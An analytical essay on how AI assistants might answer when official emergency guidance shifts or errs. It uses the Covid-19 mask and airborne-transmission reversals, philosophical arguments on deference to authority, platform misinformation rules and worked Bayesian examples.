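# How an AI assistant should answer while official guidance is changing and may be wrong

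## How official guidance changes in an emergency

Official guidance is advice to the public from a body with recognised responsibility for the matter, such as a health agency advising on masks, a weather service on when to shelter, or a fire service on when to leave. In an emergency, this advice rests on evidence that is still coming in, so it changes and is sometimes wrong. Many people now ask an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary language, and they want an answer that day, before anyone knows how the matter will turn out. The assistant's developers therefore have to decide how it should respond when guidance is shifting, when authorities disagree, or when the evidence seems to go against the official advice.

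A reversal occurs when an official body recommends what it had advised against, or the other way round. Lag is the time between good evidence becoming available and official guidance reflecting it. Both occurred during Covid-19 in 2020, and most of the documents survive with their dates.

### Masks, February to June 2020

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. In the post, reproduced by 10News, he wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching" the virus, and that if health workers could not get them, those workers and their communities would be at risk. The post linked to advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to The Hill's *Surgeon general*, the CDC at that time advised people with symptoms to wear medical masks but did not recommend that healthy people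 wear them against respiratory disease.

Five weeks later the CDC changed its advice. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings*, dated 3 April, advised people to cover their faces in grocery stores, pharmacies and other public places where keeping apart is hard. The agency cited new evidence that many infected people have no symptoms, and that those who later develop symptoms can spread the virus beforehand. Advice that only visibly sick people should wear masks misses all of these carriers. The agency listed seven supporting studies, two of them from the preceding week.

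Strictly speaking, this was only a partial reversal. Adams had been talking about whether masks protect the wearer. The CDC was now recommending home-made cloth masks, largely to stop wearers from infecting others, and it still asked the public to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles) to health workers. The two positions were consistent, but anyone who remembered only a "don't" in February and a "do" in April was roughly right.

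On 5 June, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, advised governments to encourage the general public to wear masks in certain settings where the virus was spreading widely, including shops, public transport and crowded housing (*Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, 2020). It suggested fabric masks for most people and medical masks for those aged 60 or over or with underlying illnesses. The CDC had recommended masks for the public nine weeks before WHO did.

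WHO changed its advice in June while acknowledging that the use of masks by healthy people was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence". It cited studies of spread by people without symptoms, observational evidence from countries where the public already wore masks, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping apart in many places. The figures on infection without symptoms were uncertain. WHO cited a review in which the share of infected people without symptoms ranged from 6% to 41% across studies, and a group of 63 such people in China, nine of whom had infected someone else. WHO seems to have changed its advice more because it judged a cheap precaution worth taking than because it had discovered that masks worked.

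### Airborne spread, 2020 to 2024

The other dispute was about how the virus travels. A respiratory virus can spread in droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, or in aerosols, particles small enough to float. People wash their hands, wipe surfaces and stand apart to protect themselves from droplets, but for aerosols they need ventilation, fewer people in the room, less time indoors and masks that fit.

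On 28 March 2020 WHO published a graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), headed "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". It said the droplets were "too heavy to hang in the air", advised people to keep at least a metre apart, called the contrary message on social media "INCORRECT", and asked readers to help stop misinformation. The same text went to news outlets the next day as WHO's *Coronavirus* (2020). That day WHO also updated a brief for professionals, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), which took the same view in milder terms. It said the virus spread primarily through droplets and contact "according to current evidence", a qualifier that was missing from the public version.

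Some authorities were already acting on a different view of transmission. *How Covid-19 spreads* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Tomlinson, 2022) reproduces a notice of 9 March 2020 in which the Japanese Prime Minister's office asked people to avoid closed, crowded places and conversation at close quarters. The office admitted that it did not have enough evidence to know how much these precautions would reduce infections. In Britain, members of the government's scientific advisory group had raised the possibility of other routes of transmission on 18 February, but Public Health England's advice to the public in March was still about hands, tissues and surfaces.

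WHO's position then moved in stages. In July 2020 aerosol scientists sent it an open letter offering to help. In its new brief of 9 July, WHO still treated droplets as the main route but accepted airborne spread during medical procedures that generate aerosols and, less firmly, in crowded and badly ventilated rooms. On 23 December 2021, WHO told the public in *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021) that people catch the virus by inhaling particles at conversational distance, and that aerosols can also hang in the air or travel further indoors. It used the word "airborne" for both. That month it also recommended respirators for staff in all care of Covid patients. Its expert group on infection control disagreed, as Greenhalgh and colleagues recount, and WHO added a footnote saying it had made the recommendation independently of that group.

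Part of the quarrel was over the word "airborne", which specialists had long reserved for particles below about five micrometres, while other scientists used it for anything that people inhale from the air. WHO convened about 50 experts, who spent two years on the evidence, according to KFF Health News. WHO's resulting report, published in April 2024, set out new terms but did not prescribe what governments or hospitals should do. Health Policy Watch's *New WHO Terminology to Clear Confusion over ‘Airborne’ Pathogens* reports that WHO blamed "varying terminologies" for some of the trouble, and that a number of scientists replied that WHO itself had been slow.

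Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist until November 2022, came to agree with those critics. "We should have done it much earlier, based on the available evidence", she said in an interview quoted in The Independent's *World Health Organisation chief admits key error*. But some WHO advisers defend the early position as a fair reading of the evidence at the time. Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit* includes their view in its summary of *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, Lewis's (2022) investigation of the delay for *Nature*.

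Lag is hard to measure partly because there is no neutral date at which evidence becomes good enough. WHO took about 21 months to tell the public plainly that the virus was airborne if we count from the Japanese notice of March 2020, and about 17 if we count from the scientists' letter. If the advisers are right, the count should start even later.

### Why guidance goes wrong

Officials sometimes have to give advice when there is little evidence. This was the main problem with masks in the spring of 2020, when no one had tested whether wearing them helped protect healthy people in the community against COVID-19. Officials in this position will sometimes guess wrong, but an outsider who reads the same few studies is not much more likely to be right.

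A slow body is a different problem, because the evidence exists but the guidance does not reflect it. Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute the persistence of the droplet account largely to who sat on the committees. Infection-control clinicians, whose jobs included enforcing droplet precautions in hospitals, dominated them, and WHO's expert group at first had no aerosol scientists. The officials who held to the droplet account also gave most weight to randomised trials, which are better suited to testing drugs than ventilation. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman offers another explanation in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long* (2022). He suggests that WHO sees its role as certifying what experts agree on, and a body with that role will tend to change its position after the experts have.

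Greenhalgh had taken a side in the argument, signing a letter in February 2021 that asked the British Prime Minister for better protective equipment for health workers. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, later came to much the same view of the British guidance. In March 2026 its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded in *We coped, but only just* that the initial infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed spread by contact and failed to consider how far the virus also spread by aerosol. Her finding concerns guidance for healthcare settings, not advice to the public. The inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends that such guidance cover every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule one out, and that it explain the reasons for each precaution.

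Guidance can also go wrong when it is meant to do more than inform. Adams's February post claimed that masks did not protect the public and, in the same sentence, asked people to save them for health workers. The request was reasonable, and many people would have accepted it on its own. It was also compatible with the claim, since a mask may do more for a nurse who leans over patients all day than for a shopper. But readers could not tell whether "NOT effective" was a report on the evidence or a way to protect the supply. In April the CDC separated the two issues by recommending cloth masks for the public and saying openly that it was reserving surgical masks and respirators because they were critical supplies.

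Supply shortages may also have influenced what WHO said about airborne spread. At a press conference on 11 February 2020, WHO's Director-General said that the virus was airborne and then, when prompted, corrected this to droplets. Greenhalgh and colleagues write that the reasons are not fully known, and suggest fear of public panic and the shortage of respirators as possible ones. This is conjecture, but the early droplet message may have resulted from a combination of thin evidence, a narrow committee and a lack of respirators.

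The remaining cause is political direction, in which a government orders an agency to change its guidance for reasons that have little to do with evidence. This happened in 2025 to the CDC's web page on vaccines and autism. Political direction isn't needed to explain either of the Covid timelines. When the evidence was thin or the committee slow, the newest version of the guidance is usually the best one, because later versions tend to correct earlier mistakes. After political interference, an older version may be more accurate, so an assistant that always follows the latest one may repeat errors that the interference introduced.

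A body that changes its advice when the evidence changes is doing its job, so a reversal alone does not show that the earlier advice was careless. To show that, one has to establish that the evidence against it was available at the time. For airborne spread, Swaminathan's admission strongly suggests that it was. The February advice on masks is harder to judge. Several of the studies that the CDC listed in April had appeared online by the end of February, but they were small and included reports on a single contact in Germany and on family clusters. A careful reader might have taken them as a warning but could hardly have called them proof.

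### What an assistant has to go on

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text. The model's training cutoff is the date after which little or none of that text was written. Suppose that today's technology had existed in 2020, and that a developer had trained a model with a cutoff of 15 March. The model would have learned that the CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people. Without newer information, it would have given the same answer in May, after the advice had changed. The training data also cover the last weeks before a cutoff thinly, because people go on writing about events for years afterwards. An emergency may well begin after the cutoff, in which case the training data contain nothing about it.

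The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the assistant looks up current documents, mostly by web search, before it answers. This helps a great deal, but the pages it finds vary in date and quality, as the Covid documents show. WHO's brief of 29 March 2020 is still on its website, below a note pointing to the July version. WHO's fact check of the same date is also still online, on a press-release service, with no correction. An assistant that found only the fact check would read that WHO considered airborne spread a false rumour. Dates can also mislead. A US government catalogue of web content lists the CDC page on cloth face coverings, written in April 2020, as updated in June 2026, so a program that ranked pages by that date would treat six-year-old advice as new.

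People also repeat official guidance after it has changed. Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) found Surgeon General Adams's old comments on masks recirculating in April and May 2020, after he and the CDC had changed their position. A single AI assistant may repeat one outdated page to far more people, and chatbots have already made errors in live emergencies.

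The company that builds an assistant also shapes its answers through training and written rules, and a business that puts the assistant into its own product can usually add more rules. A rule might require the assistant to refer all health questions to the national agency, never to contradict that agency, or to give its own view when asked. The people who write these rules generally do so before the emergency, without knowing which of the four causes of bad guidance the assistant will face.

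With sources like these, an assistant will often be unsure, so its stated confidence should match how often it is right. This match is called calibration. Suppose an assistant gives 70% confidence to a hundred separate claims. If about seventy prove true, it is well calibrated. If only fifty do, it is overconfident, and if ninety do, it is underconfident. One wrong answer at 70% proves very little, because about three in ten should be wrong. A wrong answer stated with certainty, such as "NOT airborne", is far more damaging.

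However, an assistant can be well calibrated without knowing much. On a set of yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes, an assistant that always answered "50%" would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Advice can also be specific even when confidence is low. The Japanese notice of March 2020 openly stated that evidence was missing, but still specified which rooms to avoid.

### Four views of how the assistant should answer

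On 30 March 2020, four days before the CDC changed its advice, an American might have asked an AI assistant whether to cover their face in the grocery store. One view is that the assistant should repeat official guidance and say that the CDC does not recommend masks for healthy people. A second is that it should weigh the evidence itself and say that, given the studies of spread by people without symptoms, a face covering is probably worthwhile whatever the current advice. A third is that it should explain what the CDC advises and what other authorities and researchers think and why, then leave the decision to the user. A fourth is that it should advise on what to do without settling who is right. It could recommend wearing a cloth scarf, which costs almost nothing and doesn't use up masks that nurses need, and keeping a distance as well.

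## The case for repeating official guidance

An assistant that followed this view would have given the shopper one answer on 30 March 2020 and the opposite answer a week later, once the CDC had changed its advice on masks. Defenders of the view can accept that the CDC was wrong at least once. They claim only that people who cannot check the science themselves will do better, over many questions, by taking the agency's word than by relying on an AI model that second-guesses it. Adopting a body's view because that body holds it is called deference, and the best philosophical case for it comes from a theory of when people should follow instructions.

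### Raz's argument for following an authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain how it can be reasonable to follow someone else's instructions against one's own judgement. He began with the reasons people already have. Even without official guidance, the shopper has reason to avoid catching the virus, to avoid passing it on and to leave masks for nurses. Raz's next premise is that an authority should base its instructions on those reasons, not on what suits its officials.

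He then proposed a test, the normal justification thesis. As quoted in *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021), it holds that an authority normally establishes its standing over someone by showing that he is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by following its instructions than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The test applies to a particular person and subject, so an agency might pass it for the shopper but not for a professor of aerosol physics, or on vaccines but not on ventilation.

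Raz concluded that when an authority passes the test, its instruction should replace the person's own reasons. "The decision is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends", he wrote, in a passage that Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. This strong form of deference is called preemption. Under a weaker form, the person would weigh the instruction, perhaps heavily, alongside their other reasons.

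### Preemption in matters of belief

Raz was writing about action, but much official guidance consists of factual claims, such as that a virus spreads in droplets. Linda Zagzebski extended the argument to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that adopting their belief is more likely to give me one that "survives my conscientious self-reflection" than working it out myself. Even thermometers and satellite navigation count as authorities in this sense, though we have no duty to obey them. A thermometer's reading is better than a guess, and averaging the two would usually be less accurate than using the reading alone.

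Zagzebski holds that the authority's belief replaces one's other reasons for and against the claim. One argument for this is that the authority has often counted those reasons already. Suppose that after a flood, a town's tap water is initially judged equally likely to be safe or unsafe. One resident knows that several neighbours have fallen ill, which is three times as likely if the water is unsafe. The health department knows this too, but it also has clean laboratory results, which are six times as likely if the water is safe. Together, these give odds of 3 to 6 that the water is unsafe, so the department announces a one-in-three chance. If the resident then adjusts that figure for the neighbours' illness, the odds become 9 to 6, or 60%. The resident has counted the illness twice and now thinks the water is probably unsafe, although it is probably safe given all the evidence.

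Another argument is that people should rarely overrule an authority that is much more accurate than they are. Suppose an agency answers 90 out of a hundred yes-or-no questions correctly and a member of the public answers 60 correctly, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the agency will be right on 36 of those. A person who always follows the agency gets 90 right answers, while one who overrules it in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, gets about 82. Overruling the agency helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the chosen cases, and it is wrong in only one disagreement in seven. A person would have to be very good at spotting the agency's mistakes, and strong feelings about an issue are poor evidence of that skill.

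Both calculations depend on their assumptions. If the department had not heard about the neighbours, the resident would be right to take them into account. A fire service may predict a fire's path better than any resident and still not know that the far end of one street is already burning.

### Coordination, data and reach

Some emergencies require people to act together. For example, a fire service might empty a valley one district at a time because there is only one road out. An assistant might correctly judge that each household that asks would be safer leaving now, but if it told them all so, the road would jam. Even an assistant that understood the fire better than the fire service would therefore have reason to repeat the order. The same goes for rationing scarce masks. But this argument only supports coordinating what people do, which doesn't require them to agree on the facts. People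 can all stay out of crowded rooms, for example, even if they disagree about whether a virus travels in droplets.

Officials also have data that the public lacks, such as hospital admissions, unpublished laboratory results and stocks of equipment. An assistant that sees only published pages may judge an instruction unsupported because the evidence for it is not yet public. This advantage shrinks once an agency publishes its evidence, as the CDC did in April 2020 by listing the studies behind its advice on face coverings.

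Officials also answer for their mistakes. A public inquiry found fault with the British infection-control guidance, and journalists asked WHO's former chief scientist to account for the delay over airborne spread. An assistant answers users one at a time and in private, so a bad answer may never be noticed. Accountability is a reason to let officials decide, but it doesn't make them more likely to be right. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011), the philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz conflates the two. He argues that showing that people would do better by obeying someone gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for that person's authority. The objection has most force against orders, such as an order to evacuate, and less against advice about masks, because officials who give advice don't claim a right to command.

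The argument most specific to AI is that one model advises so many people that they can all be misled at once. If a million people each consult a different adviser, and each adviser is wrong one time in ten for unrelated reasons, about 100,000 people get bad advice on any given question. If all million consult one model that is wrong equally often, usually none of them get bad advice, but one time in ten all of them do. The average is the same, but the bad case is much worse, because hospitals, roads and pharmacies can absorb scattered mistakes more easily than a million identical ones. People also have no neighbour who got a different answer and might warn them.

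A model that repeats official guidance faithfully adds no errors to the agency's own. That matters while assistants still make bad mistakes, as several did over tsunami warnings in 2025. An AI system can also mislead people when it draws on whatever others are saying. Sommer (November 2026), relaying a summary of an investigation by *The Guardian*, describes a parent in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who asked a Facebook group whether to vaccinate a toddler. Two babies had died of measles in the county that year. Members replied that children cannot die of measles, and Meta's AI summarised the replies as calling the vaccine "unnecessary or even harmful". That may have been an accurate summary of the thread, but repeating the standard medical advice would have served the parent far better.

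But a model's wide reach is also a reason not to defer. When the agency is wrong, a model that defers spreads the mistake to people who might otherwise have heard something else, which removes a possible check on it. Deferring avoids the model's own errors but spreads the agency's, so whether it does more good than harm depends on which of the two errs more often on the kind of question at hand.

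### How YouTube and Facebook applied the rule

Online platforms have years of experience with a similar rule. They used it to decide which posts to remove, not to answer questions, but they too had to judge medical claims that their staff could not check.

Gigafact records that early in the pandemic Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN that anything that went against WHO recommendations "would be a violation of our policy". Taken literally, this would have barred a video explaining that the virus was airborne, since WHO was telling the public that it was not. In August 2023 YouTube (2023) sorted dozens of medical rules into three categories, covering prevention, treatment and denial that a disease exists. The rules applied to content that "contradicts local health authorities or the World Health Organization", though YouTube allowed exceptions for public hearings, personal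 testimony and discussion of particular studies.

YouTube has since narrowed the rule. It had retired its last separate Covid-19 policies by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). An earlier version of its *Medical misinformation policy* still named WHO throughout, but by July 2026 the definition no longer included WHO or the denial category. The policy then prohibited seriously harmful content that "contradicts local health authority (LHA) guidance" on particular conditions and substances. YouTube also warns there that "there may be a delay between new guidance and policy updates", which can add to the agency's own delay.

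YouTube also doesn't enforce everything that health authorities say. In October 2025 it removed colloidal silver, a liquid sold as a cure for infections, from its list of banned remedies. Naidu (2025) points out in *YouTube now allows promotion of colloidal silver* that the US Food and Drug Administration had warned in 1999 that such products are not recognised as safe and effective.

Deferring to official bodies can also expose a company to pressure that goes beyond their published advice. Engadget's *YouTube may reinstate channels banned for spreading covid and election misinformation* reports that in September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, complained to a congressional committee that the Biden administration had pressed it to take down Covid-19 videos that broke none of its rules. An assistant's developer could face similar requests, and could refuse them more easily if its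 rule were to defer only to published, dated guidance.

Facebook's treatment of the virus's origin is the best-known failure of such a rule. In March 2020 the company was removing claims that health authorities had identified as false and physically dangerous, such as the claim that distancing does not work. It put theories about the origin among claims that "don't directly result in physical harm" and left them to fact-checkers, according to Meta's *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020). On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and others, it added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to the list of claims it would remove, according to the dated updates in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). Accounts that kept sharing claims on the list also risked removal.

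The ban lasted 107 days. On 26 May 2021 Facebook announced that it would stop removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and the advice of health experts. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) notes that the change came as President Biden ordered aides to look into the virus's origin. Facebook did not say that the claim had turned out to be true. The ban's wording also did not strictly cover the accidental escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, although the public argument often mixed the two ideas.

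Facebook mistakenly applied a rule designed for dangerous advice to an open question about the past. People didn't need to know where the virus came from to stay safe that day, so the case for coordination did not apply, and investigators were still studying the question. An assistant could defer to official guidance on what to do in an outbreak and still describe the outbreak's origin as unresolved. Repeating guidance is also less restrictive than removing posts, because other people can still disagree elsewhere.

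Meta, Facebook's parent company, later made the rule more careful. Meta (2022) asked its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its content decisions, whether to keep the Covid-19 rules. The board accepted removals during a global emergency but recommended that Meta reassess each of the 80 banned claims. WHO lifted the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the board published its opinion. Meta then ended the global rules without that review and kept enforcing them only in countries that still considered Covid-19 an emergency. But in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* (2023), it agreed to explain that "false" meant false "according to the best available evidence at the time" of its latest review. An assistant could likewise date any guidance it repeats.

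As of August 2026, Meta's *Misinformation* policy still has a general rule that the company removes claims during public health emergencies when health authorities conclude that they are false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. Enforcement looks much weaker. *The Guardian* flagged more than 50 rule-breaking posts to Facebook and nearly all stayed up, according to the summary Sommer passed on. Meta has also let Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group it banned in 2022, return to Facebook and Instagram, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* (2026).

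In 2025 the US government ordered a change to the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. Both companies' lists of prohibited claims date from before that change, and in mid-2026 they still included claims linking vaccines to autism. A rule that followed whatever the CDC currently published might have reversed as soon as the page changed.

### When the authority is wrong

An assistant that defers to official guidance repeats its errors. On masks, the harm would have been small, because an assistant with retrieval would have changed its answer as soon as the CDC did. On airborne spread, it might have repeated the droplet account for more than a year. Defenders of deference can reply that the assistant should name its source, and that "the CDC does not recommend masks for healthy people" was true on 30 March 2020 whether or not masks work. But the shopper had asked what to do and would have taken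 the sentence as advice.

A better reply is that occasional errors do not refute a policy that leads to fewer errors than the alternatives. This is true, but the 90% in the earlier calculation is an average over many questions, and an agency may do much worse on a question if its committee lacks the relevant specialists. Someone who knows the committee lacks them has a reason to doubt the agency on that question, and preemption seems not to allow for such doubts.

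The philosopher Jennifer Lackey presses this objection, arguing that an authority's followers have no grounds to reject even a plainly outrageous claim because they have set aside all their own reasons. Grundmann quotes her in *Preemptive Authority* and agrees that preemption seems to leave people unable "to rationally dispute even the most outrageous expert judgments". If a health department page recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine because of a misprint, a strictly deferring assistant would repeat it. Lackey prefers to treat the expert's view as one reason, possibly a very strong one, to be weighed with the rest of the person's evidence.

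Defenders answer that preemption sets aside people's reasons about the claim but not their reasons about the source. The authority must first pass Raz's test of legitimacy, and people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it does. Placani examines this knowability condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If the department's page looks corrupted, the department never gained authority on the dose. But the main sign of corruption is the dose itself. If people can count an outrageous claim against its source, they are again using their own reasons about the claim, and the position moves much closer to Lackey's.

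To limit the damage, Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. In his example of a long sum, the total may be out by thousands without anyone being able to tell unless they redo the addition, while a tiny slip can be obvious, for instance if the total is a whole number when exactly one of the figures was not. Followers can correct clear mistakes without taking over the authority's job. For an assistant, clear mistakes would include a misprinted dose, an expired page and two documents from the same body that do not match. WHO's fact check of March 2020 might have qualified, since it was far more certain than the brief for professionals that WHO updated the next day. An assistant could have noticed the difference without knowing any aerosol physics, and could have given the more careful version.

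In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey also argues that an expert who means to exploit people benefits if they have learned to set their own reasons aside. Health agencies are rarely predatory, but they do sometimes make statements to influence behavior, and a reason to do what they ask may not be a reason to believe what they say. The shortage of masks in February 2020 gave ordinary shoppers a reason not to buy them, so Raz's argument could support following the Surgeon General's request, but the shortage was no reason to believe that masks did not work. Zagzebski's first examples, as McMyler notes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, concern what an authority believes and not what it tells people, whereas an assistant sees only what officials publish. When officials have an evident motive to slant the facts, an assistant has grounds to repeat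 their requests more readily than their factual claims.

Christoph Jäger raises another objection to preemption in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), using cases where the person and the authority already agree. Suppose the health department is 80% sure that the water is safe, and a resident's home test, which the department has not seen, would justify 60% on its own. Starting from even chances, the two together justify about 86%. Under preemption, the resident would ignore the test and stay at 80%. Dormandy (2017) argues in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?* that people who have good reasons for a belief but do not use them lose part of their justification for it.

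These objections matter little when an assistant is only passing on advice, since the resident drinks the water either way. They matter more when the assistant states how confident it is, because ignoring independent evidence makes its confidence figures less informative. Jäger (2022) also says people can gain understanding from an authority, but an instruction without reasons gives them little. A shopper who knows that face coverings mainly protect other people can work out what to do on a crowded bus, even if no guidance mentions it. The assistant can help people understand while still deferring to the agency by repeating the agency's reasons along with its advice.

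The exception for clear mistakes would still miss guidance that is current, sincere and consistent but wrong. Defenders have to accept those errors on the grounds that an assistant free to correct them would introduce more. That claim about relative accuracy could stop being true. Raz's and Zagzebski's tests compare one judge with another, and neither reserves authority for public bodies. If an assistant became right more often than the CDC on some class of questions, and users could tell, the shopper's reasons for relying on the CDC would become reasons for relying on the assistant. Only the arguments from coordination and accountability would still favour the agency.

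## The case for the assistant weighing the evidence itself

The CDC's advice in March 2020 gave the shopper some information about masks but did not have to settle the question. On the second view, an assistant should treat an official statement as evidence, often strong evidence, and weigh it alongside studies, the practice of other countries and anything else it can find. Under preemption, it would set those other reasons aside. If the assistant concludes the statement is probably wrong, it should tell the user so and say how sure it is.

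Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sets out a version of this view in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The company asks its models to be only as confident as the evidence and their reasoning justify, even where this puts them "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants them to disagree with experts when they have good reason to, and it considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy. But it asks them to be wary of promoting their own views, because a model that talks to so many people could make their views more alike.

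### What an official statement is worth

A statement is strong evidence for a claim if the speaker would be much more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. The strength of an agency's statement as evidence therefore depends on how much the agency knows and what else it is trying to achieve. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose that before hearing any official advice, an assistant gives a probability of 0.70 that masks help. Suppose also that an agency that aims only to report the evidence would say "masks do not help" with probability 0.9 if they do not help and, by honest mistake, with probability 0.1 if they do. The probability that masks help and the agency denies it is 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that they do not help and the agency says so is 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. If the agency says masks do not help, the assistant should therefore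 lower its probability that they help to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21.

Now suppose that the agency also wants to protect hospital supplies. It would say "masks do not help" with probability 0.8 if they do help and 0.95 if they do not. The two products are now 0.56 and 0.285, so belief falls only to about 0.66, because the agency would probably have said this either way. Often the assistant will not know which kind of agency it is dealing with. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it should average their probabilities of making the statement in each case, and its belief falls to 0.53.

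| What the agency is trying to do | Chance it says "do not help" if masks help | Chance it says so if they do not | Belief that masks help (0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only report the evidence | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Also protect supplies | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.45 | 0.925 | 0.53 |

A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's motive. If the agency protecting supplies said that masks *do* help, belief would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, because the agency would rarely say so unless it were true. The CDC was in roughly this position on 3 April 2020, when it recommended face coverings during a shortage, although recommending cloth ones reduced the conflict with protecting supplies.

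This calculation shows only how far the agency's statement should move the assistant from its starting estimate, not whether masks help. An assistant that started with a 0.40 probability that masks help would end at 0.36 after hearing from the agency protecting supplies, and would agree with the agency that they probably do not. The assistant has to base its starting estimate on its own reading of the studies, which is where it is most likely to make mistakes.

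### Ten agencies that copy one another

An assistant that searches the web may find ten agencies all saying that masks do not help. If all ten aimed only to report what the evidence shows, and each had examined it separately and made unrelated errors, the assistant's belief that masks help should fall from 0.70 to less than one in a billion. But if nine of them repeated the tenth, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong, so their statements add no evidence and the belief stays at 0.21, the same as after one agency's statement.

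In practice the assistant will not know whether the agencies copied. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that they did and a 10% chance that they worked independently. Its belief that masks help should then be about 0.20, barely lower than after hearing from one agency. Even if it thought the two possibilities were equally likely, its belief should be 0.16. Ten agencies working independently would almost never all make the same mistake, so if masks do help, the agreement almost certainly came from copying.

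WHO's advice on preventing Covid-19 rested largely on one expert group, according to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*. The group's clinicians were experts in areas such as wound care, where droplets are the main danger and handwashing works. A national agency that took its position on airborne spread from WHO was passing on that group's judgement, and so was every news story that quoted the agency. An assistant should therefore trace a claim to its source and count how many groups examined the evidence separately. The Japanese notice of March 2020 was stronger evidence than another statement repeating WHO's position, because the office that wrote it had evidently reached its own view.

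### When an institution's mistakes are likely to last

The example assumed that the assistant knew how often each kind of agency would be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed a way for outsiders to judge this. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he advises readers to look at who would gain by correcting a mistake and whether anyone can stop them.

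Yudkowsky uses share prices as his example of a system to trust. Thousands of traders earn money by finding mispriced shares, they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody can veto their trades. An amateur who thinks he has spotted an obvious error should suspect himself first. Yudkowsky compares this to seeing a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station. It is probably fake or glued down, since otherwise someone would have taken it.

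A central bank is different because outsiders who spot a mistake in its policy cannot make money by correcting it. Only the Bank of Japan controls the Japanese money supply, and its governors get no bonus when the economy grows, so a mistake can last even if many economists have noticed it. Yudkowsky therefore felt free to side with economics bloggers who said the bank was creating too little money. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agrees that dissent is most plausible where insiders may know the critic is right but cannot easily act on it.

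By this argument, an assistant has more reason to defer to a weather service on tomorrow's rainfall than to WHO's expert group on how a new virus spread. The weather service makes thousands of forecasts and finds out within days whether each was right. The expert group was judging a question that arises rarely, and no single event was going to prove the group wrong in public.

But poor incentives only show that a mistake could last, and Yudkowsky says he would not have been surprised if the Bank of Japan had been competent. In the worked example, poor incentives are a reason to move from the first row of the table towards the second. Only evidence on the subject itself can show that a particular statement is wrong.

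### The arguments over masks and airborne spread

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist then at the University of North Carolina, made such a case about masks. Her article in *The New York Times* appeared on 17 March 2020, according to UNC School of Information and Library Science's *Zeynep Tufekci advocates mask wearing in open letter to U.S. Governors*. That was 17 days before the CDC changed its advice, so an assistant with web search could have found the article when the shopper asked.

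In a passage reproduced in Hot Air's *Why telling people they don't need masks backfired* (2020), Tufekci asked how masks that officials called useless to the public could "magically protect the wearers" who worked in health care. This overstated the contradiction, since nurses are more exposed. But by asking the public to leave masks for nurses, officials showed that they thought masks protected somebody and that they had a motive for discouraging everyone else. Tufekci also rejected the argument that masks were useless to people who had not been taught to fit them, and she thought homemade masks might be better than none.

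An assistant could have followed most of this reasoning from the officials' own words, without specialist knowledge. The article also claimed that the message had backfired by making people distrust the authorities. A LessWrong post with the same title, *Why telling people they don't need masks backfired*, finds this plausible but points out that she gave no evidence that it had happened. An assistant that accepted her argument about masks would have needed separate evidence for her claim about trust.

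Other experts' silence did not mean that they agreed with the CDC. S. Vincent Rajkumar, a Mayo Clinic professor and journal editor, could not believe the advice but said nothing until Tufekci wrote about it. "I didn't have the guts to speak out", he says in *How Zeynep Tufekci Keeps Getting the Big Things Right* (Smith, 2020). Tufekci had expected her article to end her career as a public writer, according to *Zeynep Tufekci on the Sociology of The Moment* (Conversations with Tyler). When people are this afraid to dissent, an assistant that counts the experts on each side will underestimate how many disagree.

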